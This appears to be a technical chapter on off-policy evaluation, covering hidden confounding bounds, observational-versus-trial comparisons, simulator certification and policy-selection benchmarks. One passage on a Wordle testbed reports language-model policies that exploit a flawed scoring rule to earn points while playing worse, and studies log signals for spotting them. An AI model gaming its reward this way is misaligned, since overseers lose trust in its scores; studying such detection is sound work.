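*Sensitivity analysis* replaces the assumption of no hidden causes with a limit on how strong they are. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, express this limit as a number Γ ≥ 1. The odds of an action are the probability that the doctor chooses it divided by the probability that the doctor does not. Hidden facts about a patient may raise or lower the odds implied by the record by a factor of at most Γ, so they have no influence if Γ is 1. At the clinic, the recorded odds of drug B are 1 to 1, but the true odds are 9 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 9 for frail ones, so Γ is 9.

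For each Γ, an analyst can work out the lowest and highest values compatible with the log. Take drug B with Γ = 2. Each patient's chance of getting it then lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so each weight lies between 1.5 and 3. The weights of the patients on drug B must still average 2. The value is lowest if the 24% who did not recover all have weight 3, which leaves a weight of 1.68 for the 76% who did. Since half of all patients got drug B, its recovery rate is at least 0.5 × 0.76 × 1.68 = 0.64. The same calculation gives the other entries:

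| Limit on hidden influence, Γ | Recovery if everyone gets drug A | Recovery if everyone gets drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 45% to 62% | 70% to 80% |
| 2 | 41% to 66% | 64% to 82% |
| 3 | 36% to 69% | 52% to 84% |
| 9 | 30% to 74% | 42% to 87% |
| No limit | 27% to 77% | 38% to 88% |

Drug B appears better as long as Γ is below about 1.9. Above that, the log is compatible with either drug being better. At Γ = 9, its true value, the ranges contain the true rates of 70% and 60%. With no limit on Γ, each range is 50 points wide because half the patients did not get the drug in question, and the log does not record how they would have done on it.

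A larger log removes sampling error but does not otherwise narrow these ranges. Kallus and Zhou prove a similar result for policies that run indefinitely, where every value in the range is the true value in some environment that fits both the log and the assumptions.

The log cannot determine Γ either. Γ is 1 in the clinic where doctors toss a coin and 9 in the clinic where they respond to frailty, but the logs are indistinguishable, so any formula for estimating Γ from them would give the same results in both. Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing Γ with expert advice, for example from the doctors who made the decisions. With many decisions, a log can sometimes contradict a chosen Γ because, as Kallus and Zhou note, there may be no environment that satisfies all the assumptions. But no log can show that a chosen Γ is large enough.

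Hidden influence becomes much more damaging when it can affect every decision. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which actions have no effect at all. A hidden coin toss decides whether the outcome is good, and the logged decision-maker is slightly more likely to choose action 1 at each step when it is. Their Γ compares the odds for two patients with the same record but different hidden facts, so the clinic's 9 would be 81 on their scale. If Γ is only 2, the decision-maker in their example chooses action 1 with probability 59% when the outcome will be good and 41% when it will be bad. Always choosing action 1 and never choosing it both lead to a good outcome 50% of the time, but with ten decisions, off-policy evaluation on an unlimited log would estimate 97% for the first policy and 3% for the second.

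*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) computed lower bounds for Γ = 1.5, 2 and 10. These bounds fell further below the estimate that assumes no hidden causes as the number of decisions grew. The paper proves that its bounds become exact over long horizons, so the widening gap reflects real uncertainty.

Useful ranges over several decisions therefore require further assumptions. Kallus and Zhou assume that past actions do not influence the hidden variable, as with a patient's lasting attitude to risk. Namkoong and colleagues assume that the hidden variable affects only one known decision. In their sepsis example, this is the decision whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when the doctor may notice an illness that is not on the patient's record. Later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

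They tested this in a simulator where hidden facts changed the chance of receiving antibiotics from 31% to 69%, a Γ of 5. With their method, they could conclude that starting with antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by it, no longer supported that conclusion at 1.75. The conclusion from their method therefore held at the actual Γ, but only narrowly, and an analyst with a real log would not have known the actual Γ.

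### Estimates checked against randomised trials

To study how much hidden causes distort estimates in practice, researchers have taken programmes evaluated in randomised trials and tried to reproduce the trial results from ordinary records.

The best-known comparison of experimental and nonexperimental estimates is by the economist Robert LaLonde (1986). Imbens and Xu (2024) retell and update it in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. An American programme offered up to 12 months of supervised work training to people with very poor job prospects, including former offenders, former drug addicts and women on welfare, and assigned places at random. In the trial data, training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

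LaLonde then set aside the trial's control group and compared the trainees with people from two national surveys, as an analyst without a trial would have to do. Men in the two surveys had earned averages of about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for men in the trial. After standard adjustments for age, education and other recorded differences, many of the estimated effects were large and negative. The estimates also varied widely with the method, and checking how well each model fitted the data was little help in choosing the right one.

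Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with modern methods, including machine learning, on a subset of the men with two years of earlier earnings data. The trial estimate for this group was $1,794. With one survey as the comparison group, every method that adjusted for recorded differences gave a positive effect, and several came close to the trial estimate. With the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

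Imbens and Xu then improved the overlap by dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group. After that, the methods agreed much more closely, but not always on the right answer. With the first survey, the estimates clustered around the trial's result for the remaining men, $1,911. With the second, the trial's result was $306, but all the estimates were negative. The samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

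Without the trial, an analyst would have had no direct way to tell which survey to trust. An indirect check is the *placebo test*, which estimates the effect of a treatment on something it cannot have changed. For example, training that began after 1975 cannot have affected earnings in 1975. The trial data correctly gave an effect near zero, but with either survey, every method found a large, statistically significant negative effect. Even the survey whose main estimates happened to be about right therefore failed the test. Failing does not prove that the main estimates are wrong, because the main analysis can adjust for 1975 earnings and the placebo test cannot.

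A correct average effect does not guarantee correct predictions for a policy that treats different people differently. On the trial data, the estimated effect of training ranged from −$236 to $3,817 depending on a man's characteristics. With the survey that got the average right, it ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. A rule that used the survey-based estimates to decide whom to train would have turned away more than a quarter of the trainees because their estimated effects were negative.

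LaLonde's comparison groups came from different surveys and had few recorded characteristics. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had far better data. They used 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations and more than 5,000 recorded features per user. In each experiment, they ignored the randomised control group and compared users who saw the advertisement with users who could have seen it but did not. They adjusted for the recorded features in two ways, by matching users with similar estimated chances of seeing the advertisement, and by *double machine learning*, which also models the outcomes. The table gives the median increase in each outcome among users who saw the advertisement:

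| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, but its median estimate for final steps was still almost five times too high. Gordon and others had already concluded from 15 Facebook experiments, in a 2019 study, that "even good data prove inadequate" (quoted in *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*, 2019).

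Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook chooses which advertisement to show a user partly based on how likely the user is to respond, and it makes this choice in an auction whose details it does not usually store. Gordon and colleagues describe a method by another researcher, Tunuguntla, that did reproduce a trial's result, but it used detailed records of the bids in each auction. This fits the advice in the RL Theory notes to record whatever the decisions depended on.

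These comparisons do not show that estimates from records are always biased. When Imbens and Xu reanalysed a study of lottery winners, they had six years of earlier earnings data, and the placebo tests showed no sign of bias. But in the advertising study, bias remained after adjustment for thousands of features, so a database's size is a poor reason to assume that it contains every cause that matters.

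### A declared limit on how fast the error varies

An assumption about smoothness can fill gaps in coverage. If a model's error cannot change much between similar cases, measuring the error in one case bounds it in similar ones. In the trilemma for robot plans, a sound and finite guarantee required some limit on that change. To use ForeReach, the certifier that Huang and colleagues built, an engineer must declare the limit in advance.

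Suppose a vehicle's simulator is off by 0.20 at a speed of 10 and by 0.26 at a speed of 18, and the engineer declares that the error changes by at most 0.01 per unit of speed. At a speed of 15, the first measurement limits the error to between 0.15 and 0.25, and the second limits it to between 0.23 and 0.29. The error at 15 must therefore lie between 0.23 and 0.25. ForeReach computes such a range for every component of the vehicle's state, with an allowance for measurement noise, and carries the uncertainty through the plan. It certifies the plan only if all the resulting positions avoid the obstacles and stay inside the region the declaration covers.

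The data can refute the declaration. If the error at speed 18 had been 0.30, it would have changed by 0.10 over eight units of speed, but the declaration allows only 0.08. ForeReach checks every pair of measurements this way and certifies nothing if any pair fails. Even if every pair passes, the error could still rise and fall steeply between two measured speeds. The declaration therefore needs support from outside the data, such as known physics with limits on the mass or the tyre friction.

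Huang and colleagues compared the assumptions behind six families of methods. Only two, a declared smoothness limit and the stricter assumption that the error is linear, could be contradicted by one-step measurements and would also, if true, support a guarantee away from the data.

ForeReach worked well when its declarations were correct. It certified 49% of the safe simulated vehicle plans that stayed in a corridor with measurements when it had 25 measurements, and 98% when it had 400. In another test, where a learned policy produced the plans, it declined 5% of the plans in the quarter closest to the data and 96% of those in the quarter furthest away. Placing 400 measurements along the policy's likely routes, instead of on a fixed grid, raised the share of safe plans ForeReach certified from 70% to 97%.

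Huang and colleagues also tested a declared limit that was too low. The simulator's error was flat at every measured point but grew quickly above a certain speed. The true limit was 31.7 times the declared one, yet every pair of measurements passed the check, and ForeReach certified a plan that ran into an obstacle. When they halved the declared limit, making it even less accurate, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions. Estimating the limit from the data would not have helped either, because three standard estimators all returned zero.

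### Refuting, confirming and reporting a range

An assumption allows some environments and excludes others. A log refutes the assumption if no allowed environment could plausibly have produced that log. Confirming the assumption would require ruling out every excluded environment, which is often impossible because one of them produces exactly the same log as an allowed one. The clinic where doctors respond to frailty produces the same log as the clinic where they toss a coin, and a simulator error with a steep bump between measurements has the same measured values as one without the bump. Bellman completeness can also fail without the log showing it, as it did when every patient was unique and a coin toss had fixed each outcome in advance.

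Passing a test is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the test was to detect a violation. A placebo test with six years of earnings is fairly demanding. ForeReach's pairwise check was a weak test of the wrong declaration, because none of the measurements came from speeds where the error was growing. The learner can only guess how likely a test was to detect a violation, because that depends on what the violation would look like.

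Some assumptions do not need testing because the way the data were collected makes them true. If a computer prescribes drugs at random using stored probabilities, and nobody overrides it, the clinic knows that no hidden cause influenced the choice of drug. It knows this from how it ran the computer and could not establish it from the logged data alone.

Where nobody can arrange this, reporting a range with its assumption is more honest than reporting a single number, and often more useful. The clinic's figures of 76% and 54% depend on Γ being exactly 1, which is hard to believe of doctors who examine their patients. If the clinic instead reports that drug B is better as long as hidden facts change the odds by a factor of less than 1.9, the director can investigate that condition by asking doctors how they prescribe. Doctors can answer that, though they cannot say how wrong a value estimate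 is. For example, a doctor who remembers giving drug A to nine out of ten frail patients knows that the true factor is far larger than 1.9.

A range also lets people with different beliefs about Γ use the same analysis, since each can read the table row that matches their own. If the decision is the same in every plausible row, nobody has to determine the exact strength of the hidden influence.

The drawback of a cautious assumption is that it may leave some safe plans uncertified. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues derived ForeReach's smoothness limit from ranges of possible vehicle parameters instead of exact values. ForeReach certified 99% of the safe plans in the corridor with ranges of ±5%, and 87% with ranges of ±20%. In both cases, it certified none of the unsafe plans that went far from the data.

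## Whether computable scores track the true error

A clinic that cannot certify the error in its value estimates might still choose a good policy if better policies usually get higher scores. Researchers can test whether they do when the true environment is known, typically because it is a simulator. They score each candidate policy from a log, then run it in the simulator to find its true value.

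Two measures summarize the agreement. The *rank correlation* is 1 if the scores put the candidates in the correct order, −1 if they reverse it, and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. The *regret* is how far the top-scoring candidate falls short of the best one. Researchers often rescale it so that choosing the best candidate gives 0 and choosing the worst gives 1.

### Value estimates for simulated robots

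*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) is the standard comparison. Its tasks range from balancing a pole to controlling a running humanoid, a robot hand and a four-legged robot in a maze. Each task has 10 to 96 candidate policies, and Fu and colleagues ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its value.

Fu and colleagues split the tasks into two groups. In the easier group, the logs came from policies still in training, so they contained both good and bad behaviour, and the candidate policies had learned from those same logs. In the harder group, the logs came from sources such as random actions, human demonstrations or a single expert policy, and the candidates had been trained separately. The rank correlations were 0.69 for the easier group and 0.25 for the harder one. For normally distributed values, a score with a rank correlation of 0.69 would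 order about 75% of pairs of policies correctly. At 0.25 it would order about 58% correctly, not much better than chance.

No method was best everywhere. Fitted Q evaluation and learned models clearly beat importance sampling in the easier group, but importance sampling was among the best methods for the running humanoid. In the harder group, fitted Q evaluation had the lowest average error and regret, while importance sampling ranked the policies better. When the best learned model did badly, it gave all the policies similar values. Fitted Q evaluation's failures were worse for someone who plans to use the policy with the highest estimate, because it greatly overestimated poor policies.

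The log can matter as much as the task. In one task, a simulated hand has to move a ball to a target. With a log of human demonstrations, the regret was 0.17 for fitted Q evaluation and 0.63 for importance sampling, although the 0.63 is imprecise. With a log from an expert program, the regret was 1.00 for fitted Q evaluation and 0.18 for importance sampling. A regret of 1.00 means that fitted Q evaluation chose the worst policy available, so an engineer who had learned to trust it from the first log would have been misled on the second.

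Some of these results reflect Fu and colleagues' decision to withhold the logging probabilities from the benchmark, which meant importance sampling had to use estimates of them. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities in similar environments and got more accurate results from importance sampling and doubly robust estimates. A website that records its probabilities can therefore expect importance sampling to do better than it did in the benchmark, but a hospital usually can't, because it has to estimate them.

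### Training scores and Atari games

Programs also report numbers during training, and using them takes no extra computation. Nie and colleagues tested two of these numbers, the observed score (the average squared one-step gap) and the predicted value, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a total of 36 policies on three logs, then picked the policy with the lowest observed score or the one with the highest predicted value. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

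| Log | Return and correlation, lowest observed score | Return and correlation, highest predicted value | Best available return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 334 (−0.09) | 334 (−0.15) | 345 |
| Half-trained policy | 1,476 (0.42) | 2,381 (0.21) | 2,470 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 328 (−0.18) | 328 (−0.09) | 3,658 |

Even the best correlation, 0.42, means that only 71% of pairs were in the right order. A score with lower correlation can also have lower regret, because regret depends only on the top-ranked policy, and a score can rank a good policy first while misordering many of the others. On the log from a half-trained policy, predicted value had the lower correlation, but its top-ranked policy earned 96% of the best return, compared with 60% for the observed score's. On the log with expert behaviour, where there was most to gain, the top-ranked policy under both scores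 earned 9% of the best return.

The choice of evaluator and its settings can greatly affect the quality of the resulting policy. Nie and colleagues tested this in a sepsis simulator that hides part of each patient's state, where the best available policy was worth 7.86. They tried fitted Q evaluation with eight different settings. One led to a policy worth 2.84, and the other seven led to policies worth between −14 and −76. Three versions of importance sampling led to policies worth between 4.5 and 6.8. Fitted Q evaluation assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant, so anyone who knew that this was false had a reason to prefer importance sampling. Without that knowledge, it is much harder to tell from the log which method to prefer.

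Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found similar problems with Atari video games, using logs that other researchers had designed for offline learning. They trained 90 policies with one algorithm, varying how long it trained and how pessimistic it was, and scored each policy with fitted Q evaluation on five random samples of the data. The estimates showed little tendency to rise with the true scores, as a useful evaluator's estimates would.

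They then tested the whole procedure on two games, Breakout and Seaquest. They split a million recorded moves in half, using one half to train the candidates and the other to choose among them. Neither fitted Q evaluation nor their own method based on Bellman errors consistently beat picking a candidate at random. On Breakout, when the candidates had trained only briefly, the Bellman-error method tended to pick the least trained ones, probably because their value estimates, and therefore their Bellman errors, were still small.

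Results were much better in two simple control tasks, where Liu and colleagues could make sure that the log covered every candidate. Fitted Q evaluation had little regret once it had about 1,000 episodes. The most consistent method used fitted Q evaluation to shortlist ten policies and Bellman errors to choose among them. Liu and colleagues suggest that fitted Q evaluation is usually good at finding a group that contains strong policies, even when its first choice is poor. If so, it is better suited to a clinic that can closely examine ten policies than to one that must adopt its first choice.

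### Penalties and the true model error

Uncertainty penalties need to be large where the learned model is wrong. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used two simulated robots to test whether this holds. In one experiment, they trained an ensemble of models on one log and compared its penalties with its true errors on logs from other policies.

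Their other test was closer to how a learner uses a model. They trained policies inside the model without any penalty, and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each step of these policies' simulated runs in the true simulator to find the model's error. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error:

| Penalty | Halfcheetah, other logs | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
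|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread, as in MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two networks, as in MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The top three penalties are informative, which helps explain why penalised methods work as well as they do. The bottom two also come from published methods but are nearly useless on Halfcheetah. One was designed for a different kind of model, and the other for learners with far less data. A learner with only logged data could compute all five penalties but would not have this table to show which ones are informative.

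For Halfcheetah, the good penalties also became less accurate on policies that exploit the model's errors. This is a serious weakness, because the penalty is meant to prevent such policies. A high correlation is also not enough for MOPO's guarantee, which requires a penalty at least as large as the error at every state-action pair. A penalty that is always a tenth of the error correlates perfectly with it but doesn't meet this requirement.

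*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured how well a computable score matches the true error, both in rank order and in size. The score came from a published neural network that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network has five output heads that each make their own prediction, and its designers penalize disagreement between the heads when they train walking policies inside the network. After 100 simulated steps, or two seconds of walking, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error.

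Part of that figure arises because errors and disagreement both tend to grow as a simulation continues. With the run and the number of steps held fixed, the correlation was 0.42. The disagreement was also far too small. If it had been a correct standard deviation for normal errors, 68% of outcomes would have fallen within that distance of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply it by 6.6 after one step, by 31 after 100 steps and by 42 after 368. A learner can compensate for a constant factor by raising the penalty weight λ, but no single λ corrects a factor that grows during the simulation.

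### Better predictions and worse walking

In an audit published in November 2026, Singh also asked which checks on a simulator predict whether policies trained in it will make a robot walk. All the data were simulated, and the true environment was Singh's hand-built physics model of the robot. The original designers' policy fell in only one of 80 runs in that model.

In the main experiment, Singh trained the published simulator a little further on data from the physics model. He tested 18 of the resulting copies by training two or three new policies in each and running those policies in the physics model. The walking score measured how closely a policy followed commands for speed and direction. The designers' policy scored 0.94, and standing still scored 0.07.

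All 18 copies predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Even so, 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. At the usual training rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this. The rank correlations below cover the 18 copies and the original. For errors and disagreement, lower values count as better, and the figures marked "about" follow from differences that Singh reports:

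| Check on the simulator | Rank correlation with walking |
|---|---|
| Prediction error, 8 steps ahead | about −0.4 |
| Prediction error, 100 steps ahead | 0.16 |
| Prediction error, 368 steps ahead | about 0.3 |
| Whether predicted joint angles match predicted joint speeds | about 0.3 |
| How well the designers' policy follows commands inside the simulator | 0.79 |
| Disagreement between heads while the designers' policy runs | 0.84 |

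The three simulators with the lowest prediction error one step ahead all failed, as did the three with the lowest error eight steps ahead. Those with the lowest error 368 steps ahead did much better, with an average walking score of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the best three.

More data did not solve the problem. Singh trained new simulators from scratch on 6 million recorded steps. The best of these had a lower error than the published simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but more than twice its error at 368. The designers' policy fell in 39% of simulated episodes in the new simulator and in none in the published one. Singh traces part of this failure to mistakes in how the new simulators scaled and used their training data, so it may not be a general result.

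The best explanation is lack of coverage. Singh measured prediction error along recorded movements, but a policy in training tries other movements. In an earlier test with three simulators trained on the designers' published recording, the new policies strayed about seven times as far from the training data as the designers' policy did. That recording contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls, so the simulators almost never predicted a fall. At most 0.2% of their simulated episodes ended in one, while the same policies fell in every run of the physics model. These three simulators also predicted higher returns than the published simulator, so a learner that ranked simulators by predicted return would have preferred them.

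Prediction error was still useful for rejecting badly damaged simulators. Singh made eight compressed copies of the published simulator by rounding or deleting some of its weights. Of the original and its eight copies, only three produced walking policies, and those three had the lowest prediction errors. When Singh added the compressed copies to the other 19 simulators, the correlation between walking and the 100-step error rose from 0.16 to 0.47. But a small error was a poor reason to accept a simulator, so Singh recommends using prediction error "as a first filter only" and then testing the policies themselves.

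Of the checks that need few resources, running a trusted policy inside the simulator worked best, but the evidence is limited because this was a secondary result and the main planned comparisons were inconclusive. All 19 simulators are derived from the one in which the designers' policy works, so the check may mostly measure how much a copy differs from the original. It also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

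In the first round, Singh measured the policies' true performance by their total reward in the physics model. This measure misleadingly ranked two of the most damaged simulators third and fourth out of nine, because their policies stood still and never fell. Singh introduced the walking score afterwards.

### Comparisons with online tests

Companies can check their estimates with an A/B test, which gives a random share of customers a new version of a system and compares the results with those of the old one. In *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, Egg (2025) used past transactions at Adyen, a payments company, to evaluate new versions of its recommender system, and found that the estimates correlated strongly with A/B test results. Egg projects that the system will produce between 9 and 54 million additional transactions over six months. That is a rough forecast, but the company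 mainly needs to know which versions are worth testing, because its A/B tests were slow, costly and often inconclusive.

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (Guha and Pathak, 2025) applies off-policy evaluation to resource allocation, partly because A/B tests are often slow.

Egg's result is more relevant to practice than results from simulators because it involves real customers. But it also comes from favourable conditions, since a company can record its logging probabilities and a new version of a working system often resembles the old one. Estimates can stay far too high when the records leave out part of how the system made its choices, as happened in the Facebook advertising experiments even after adjustment for thousands of features. Companies also tend to run A/B tests on versions that already look promising, so a strong correlation among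 tested versions may not hold for the ones they rejected.

### Warning signs in the log

The measurements support using scores to narrow a list of candidates. The scores worked well in the easier half of Fu and colleagues' benchmark, in simple control tasks with good coverage, on damaged robot simulators and at Adyen. But in other tasks, the same kinds of scores performed at chance level or worse. It would therefore help if a learner could tell from its log which case it is in.

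A learner that knows the logging probabilities can partly assess its estimation error. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small experiment in which a language model plays Wordle with 156 possible words, so every action probability is known exactly. For one policy close to the logging policy, the estimate from the log was 0.397, and actual play gave between about 0.385 and 0.401. The experiment also included policies that exploit a flawed scoring rule, earning more points while playing worse. For every such policy tested, the effective sample size rounded to zero percent of the log.

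The warning was correct, since the log contained almost no evidence about those policies. But the best of the genuinely improved policies also had a share of only 0.03, below the study's threshold for a reliable estimate. A low effective sample size therefore does not show whether a policy is good or bad. Rejecting every policy with a low share would have excluded the cheating policies, but also the best improvement. The study trained each policy only once, so its numbers are tentative.

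Disagreement between scores is another warning that a learner can detect itself, because if two evaluators give clearly different values for the same policy, at least one is wrong. In the sepsis simulator, eight settings of the same evaluator led to policies of very different quality. In the Atari tests, fitted Q evaluation gave different values on different samples of the log, which a learner could discover by repeating the calculation.

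Agreement between scores is weaker evidence. For the ANYmal simulators, one-step and eight-step prediction errors both favored simulators that failed. Both errors were measured on the same kind of recorded walking, so they missed the same problems. Agreement is stronger evidence when the scores depend on different assumptions, as importance sampling and a learned model do, though a hidden cause could still bias both.

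### From benchmarks to a new environment

A method's strong record on past problems is a reason to trust it on the next one if the next problem is similar. If a method had chosen a good policy in all 20 environments randomly sampled from some population, the clinic could be 95% confident that it fails in less than 14% of that population. This guarantee requires no knowledge of P in any new environment, but it applies only to an environment drawn from the same population. Hospitals and simulated robots were not sampled from a common population.

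The benchmarks are also narrow, and methods from 2025 still use many of the same tasks and measures. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses the measures of Fu and colleagues and five of their baseline methods, and *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tests its method on ten policies for each of several tasks from the same collection of simulated robots. Shared tasks make methods comparable, but they also give designers years of experience with environments whose true values anyone can look up. As Liu and colleagues point out, designers often tune their algorithms' settings in these environments too, so the published scores may be much better than a user with only a log can expect.

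A new environment can also differ in ways that the usual tasks do not test. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) simulated occasionally enormous rewards with infinite variance. Over 400 trials, a standard method that fits values by minimizing squared error often produced estimates outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2, while a method that first estimates the whole distribution of returns stayed within that range every time. The standard method may be adequate for a robot with moderate rewards at each step, but its record there would be a poor guide to its accuracy on an insurer's losses.

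Adyen is in a better position than the clinic. Each A/B test adds to a record of how well the estimates work for its own customers and system. That record is useful because the next version will probably resemble earlier ones, but it becomes less relevant as the company considers larger changes. The clinic has no such record, because it has never followed one of its predictions and counted how many patients recovered.

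## What a small number of new trials adds

The clinic could find out how good its new policy is by treating some patients with it and counting recoveries. Many researchers think such a trial is necessary, and that a log is mainly useful for deciding what to try. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) argues that estimates from logs are not yet precise enough to decide which policy to deploy. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same view.

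### The price of a direct trial

When the clinic runs the target policy, its new patients come from the population that the policy's value is about. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as it did to held-out prediction errors. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the number of independent trials that fixes the value to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, 738 trials are enough, regardless of the number of states or steps. In the earlier case of 20 binary decisions, importance sampling needed about 200 million logged histories for a standard error of 0.05. With 738 direct trials, the standard error is below 0.02.

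Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many trials, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. If the clinic gave drug B to 738 patients of all kinds, a typical interval would run from 0.73 to 0.83, which would rule out the model's prediction of 0.87 but not a small improvement on the doctors' 0.81.

The clinic can make the trial more useful by using the log to choose which patients to enrol. The log has plenty of data on both drugs for mild cases, so the clinic could enrol only severe ones. A typical interval for their recovery rate on drug B would run from 0.45 to 0.55, below the 0.6 that the log gives for drug A. If the clinic suspects that a hidden cause distorts the 0.6, it can assign both drugs at random in the trial. But if 738 severe patients receive the worse drug, about 74 fewer of them will recover.

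Comparing similar policies also takes many trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that a test needs about 356 trials per policy to distinguish a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testers can run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the answer is clear. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test of this kind that needs up to 32% fewer trials with the same error rates. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores that record more than success or failure.

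An imperfect simulator can also help. The method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs the policy both on the real robot and in simulation in some randomly chosen test situations, then uses the differences to correct the average of many more simulations, much as DR-PPI corrected its synthetic returns. Suppose the robot succeeds half the time and the simulator gets 90% of individual outcomes right, with errors equally common in both directions. The variance of the difference is then 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the real outcomes alone, so the tester needs about 40% as many real trials for the same precision. If the simulator is no better than a coin toss, the variance is 0.5 and this simple correction makes the estimate worse. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) combine simulators with confidence bounds that remain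 valid whenever the tester stops.

### Choosing which policy to try next

If the clinic had 50 candidate policies, testing each on 738 patients would take 36,900 patients. *Active offline policy selection* uses the log to avoid most of these trials. The method, by Konyushkova and colleagues, starts with one log-based estimate per policy, usually from fitted Q evaluation. It treats this estimate and every later trial as noisy measurements of the policy's true value, and gives more weight to the less noisy ones. If the log-based estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and single trials have a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimate counts as much as 16 trials. A policy with a log-based estimate of 0.87 and an average of 0.78 over 16 trials would then have a combined estimate of 0.825.

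The method also assumes that policies that choose similar actions have similar values. It measures the average distance d̄ between two policies' actions on states from the log, and takes the covariance of their values to be

σ² exp(−d̄/ℓ)

where it fits σ and ℓ to the data. A trial of one policy therefore also changes the estimates for similar policies. At each step, the method runs the policy with the highest sum of its estimated value and a multiple of its remaining uncertainty. This favours policies that look good and policies that nobody knows much about.

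Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, Atari games and a real robot arm that stacks objects. In one set of simulated arm tasks with 200 candidate policies, it cut the regret of purely log-based selection by more than half in under 100 trials. Without the log-based estimates, it had not matched log-based selection by then. Raising the number of candidates from 25 to 200 barely affected its performance, because the added policies mostly resembled the original ones. On the real arm, it found a good policy with about as many trials as people normally use to fully evaluate two policies, according to the project's web page, *Active offline policy selection*.

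Those savings depend on the log. For the real arm, fitted Q evaluation had already ranked the policies very well from the log. When Konyushkova and colleagues started from poor log-based estimates, the trials still improved the choice, but ignoring the log could have worked better. If the best candidates have nearly equal values, a small number of trials may not separate them, though choosing the wrong one then loses little value.

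In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bozkurt and colleagues use log-based estimates only to decide the order in which to try policies. They then divide the trials between testing policies and training them further. Further training can make a policy worse, so their method uses recent trends to forecast each policy's progress a few rounds ahead, and switches when another policy looks more promising.

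None of these selection methods certifies the value of the policy it picks. Their estimates rely on assumptions about similarity or future progress, and the chosen policy may have scored well by chance. To certify its value to within 0.05 without those assumptions, the clinic would need 738 new trials of the final version.

### Acting only when the gain exceeds the error

When a policy fails, an engineer would like to know whether to improve the learned model or the planner that used it. Zhu and colleagues' September 2026 paper on Dual-Frontier divides the total loss into two parts:

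(best value − value with a perfect model) + (value with a perfect model − actual value)

The left-hand part is due to the planner, because it remains even if the planner uses the true environment as its model. The other part is due to the model, and it can be negative if the model's mistakes happen to help a limited planner. For the earlier three-action example, Zhu and colleagues proved that records of the agent's ordinary behaviour cannot determine the split. The proof also covers planners that compare actions using random simulations, even if an observer sees every simulation.

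New trials of the untried action can determine the split in that example. In general, the engineer would have to run the policy that the planner would have chosen with a perfect model, and finding that policy normally requires the true environment. Zhu and colleagues therefore certify the next decision instead of assigning blame for the last one. Their rule adopts a new policy in place of a reference policy only if

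S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the simulated gain, B is a bound on the model's error in comparing the two policies, and ξ allows for random error in the simulations. If S is larger than ξ but not large enough to cover B as well, the rule asks for more evidence about the model. At the clinic, the model predicts a gain of 0.06 from giving everyone drug B, but its error in this comparison is 0.09. Any valid B is at least that large, so the clinic would keep its present policy and look for more evidence.

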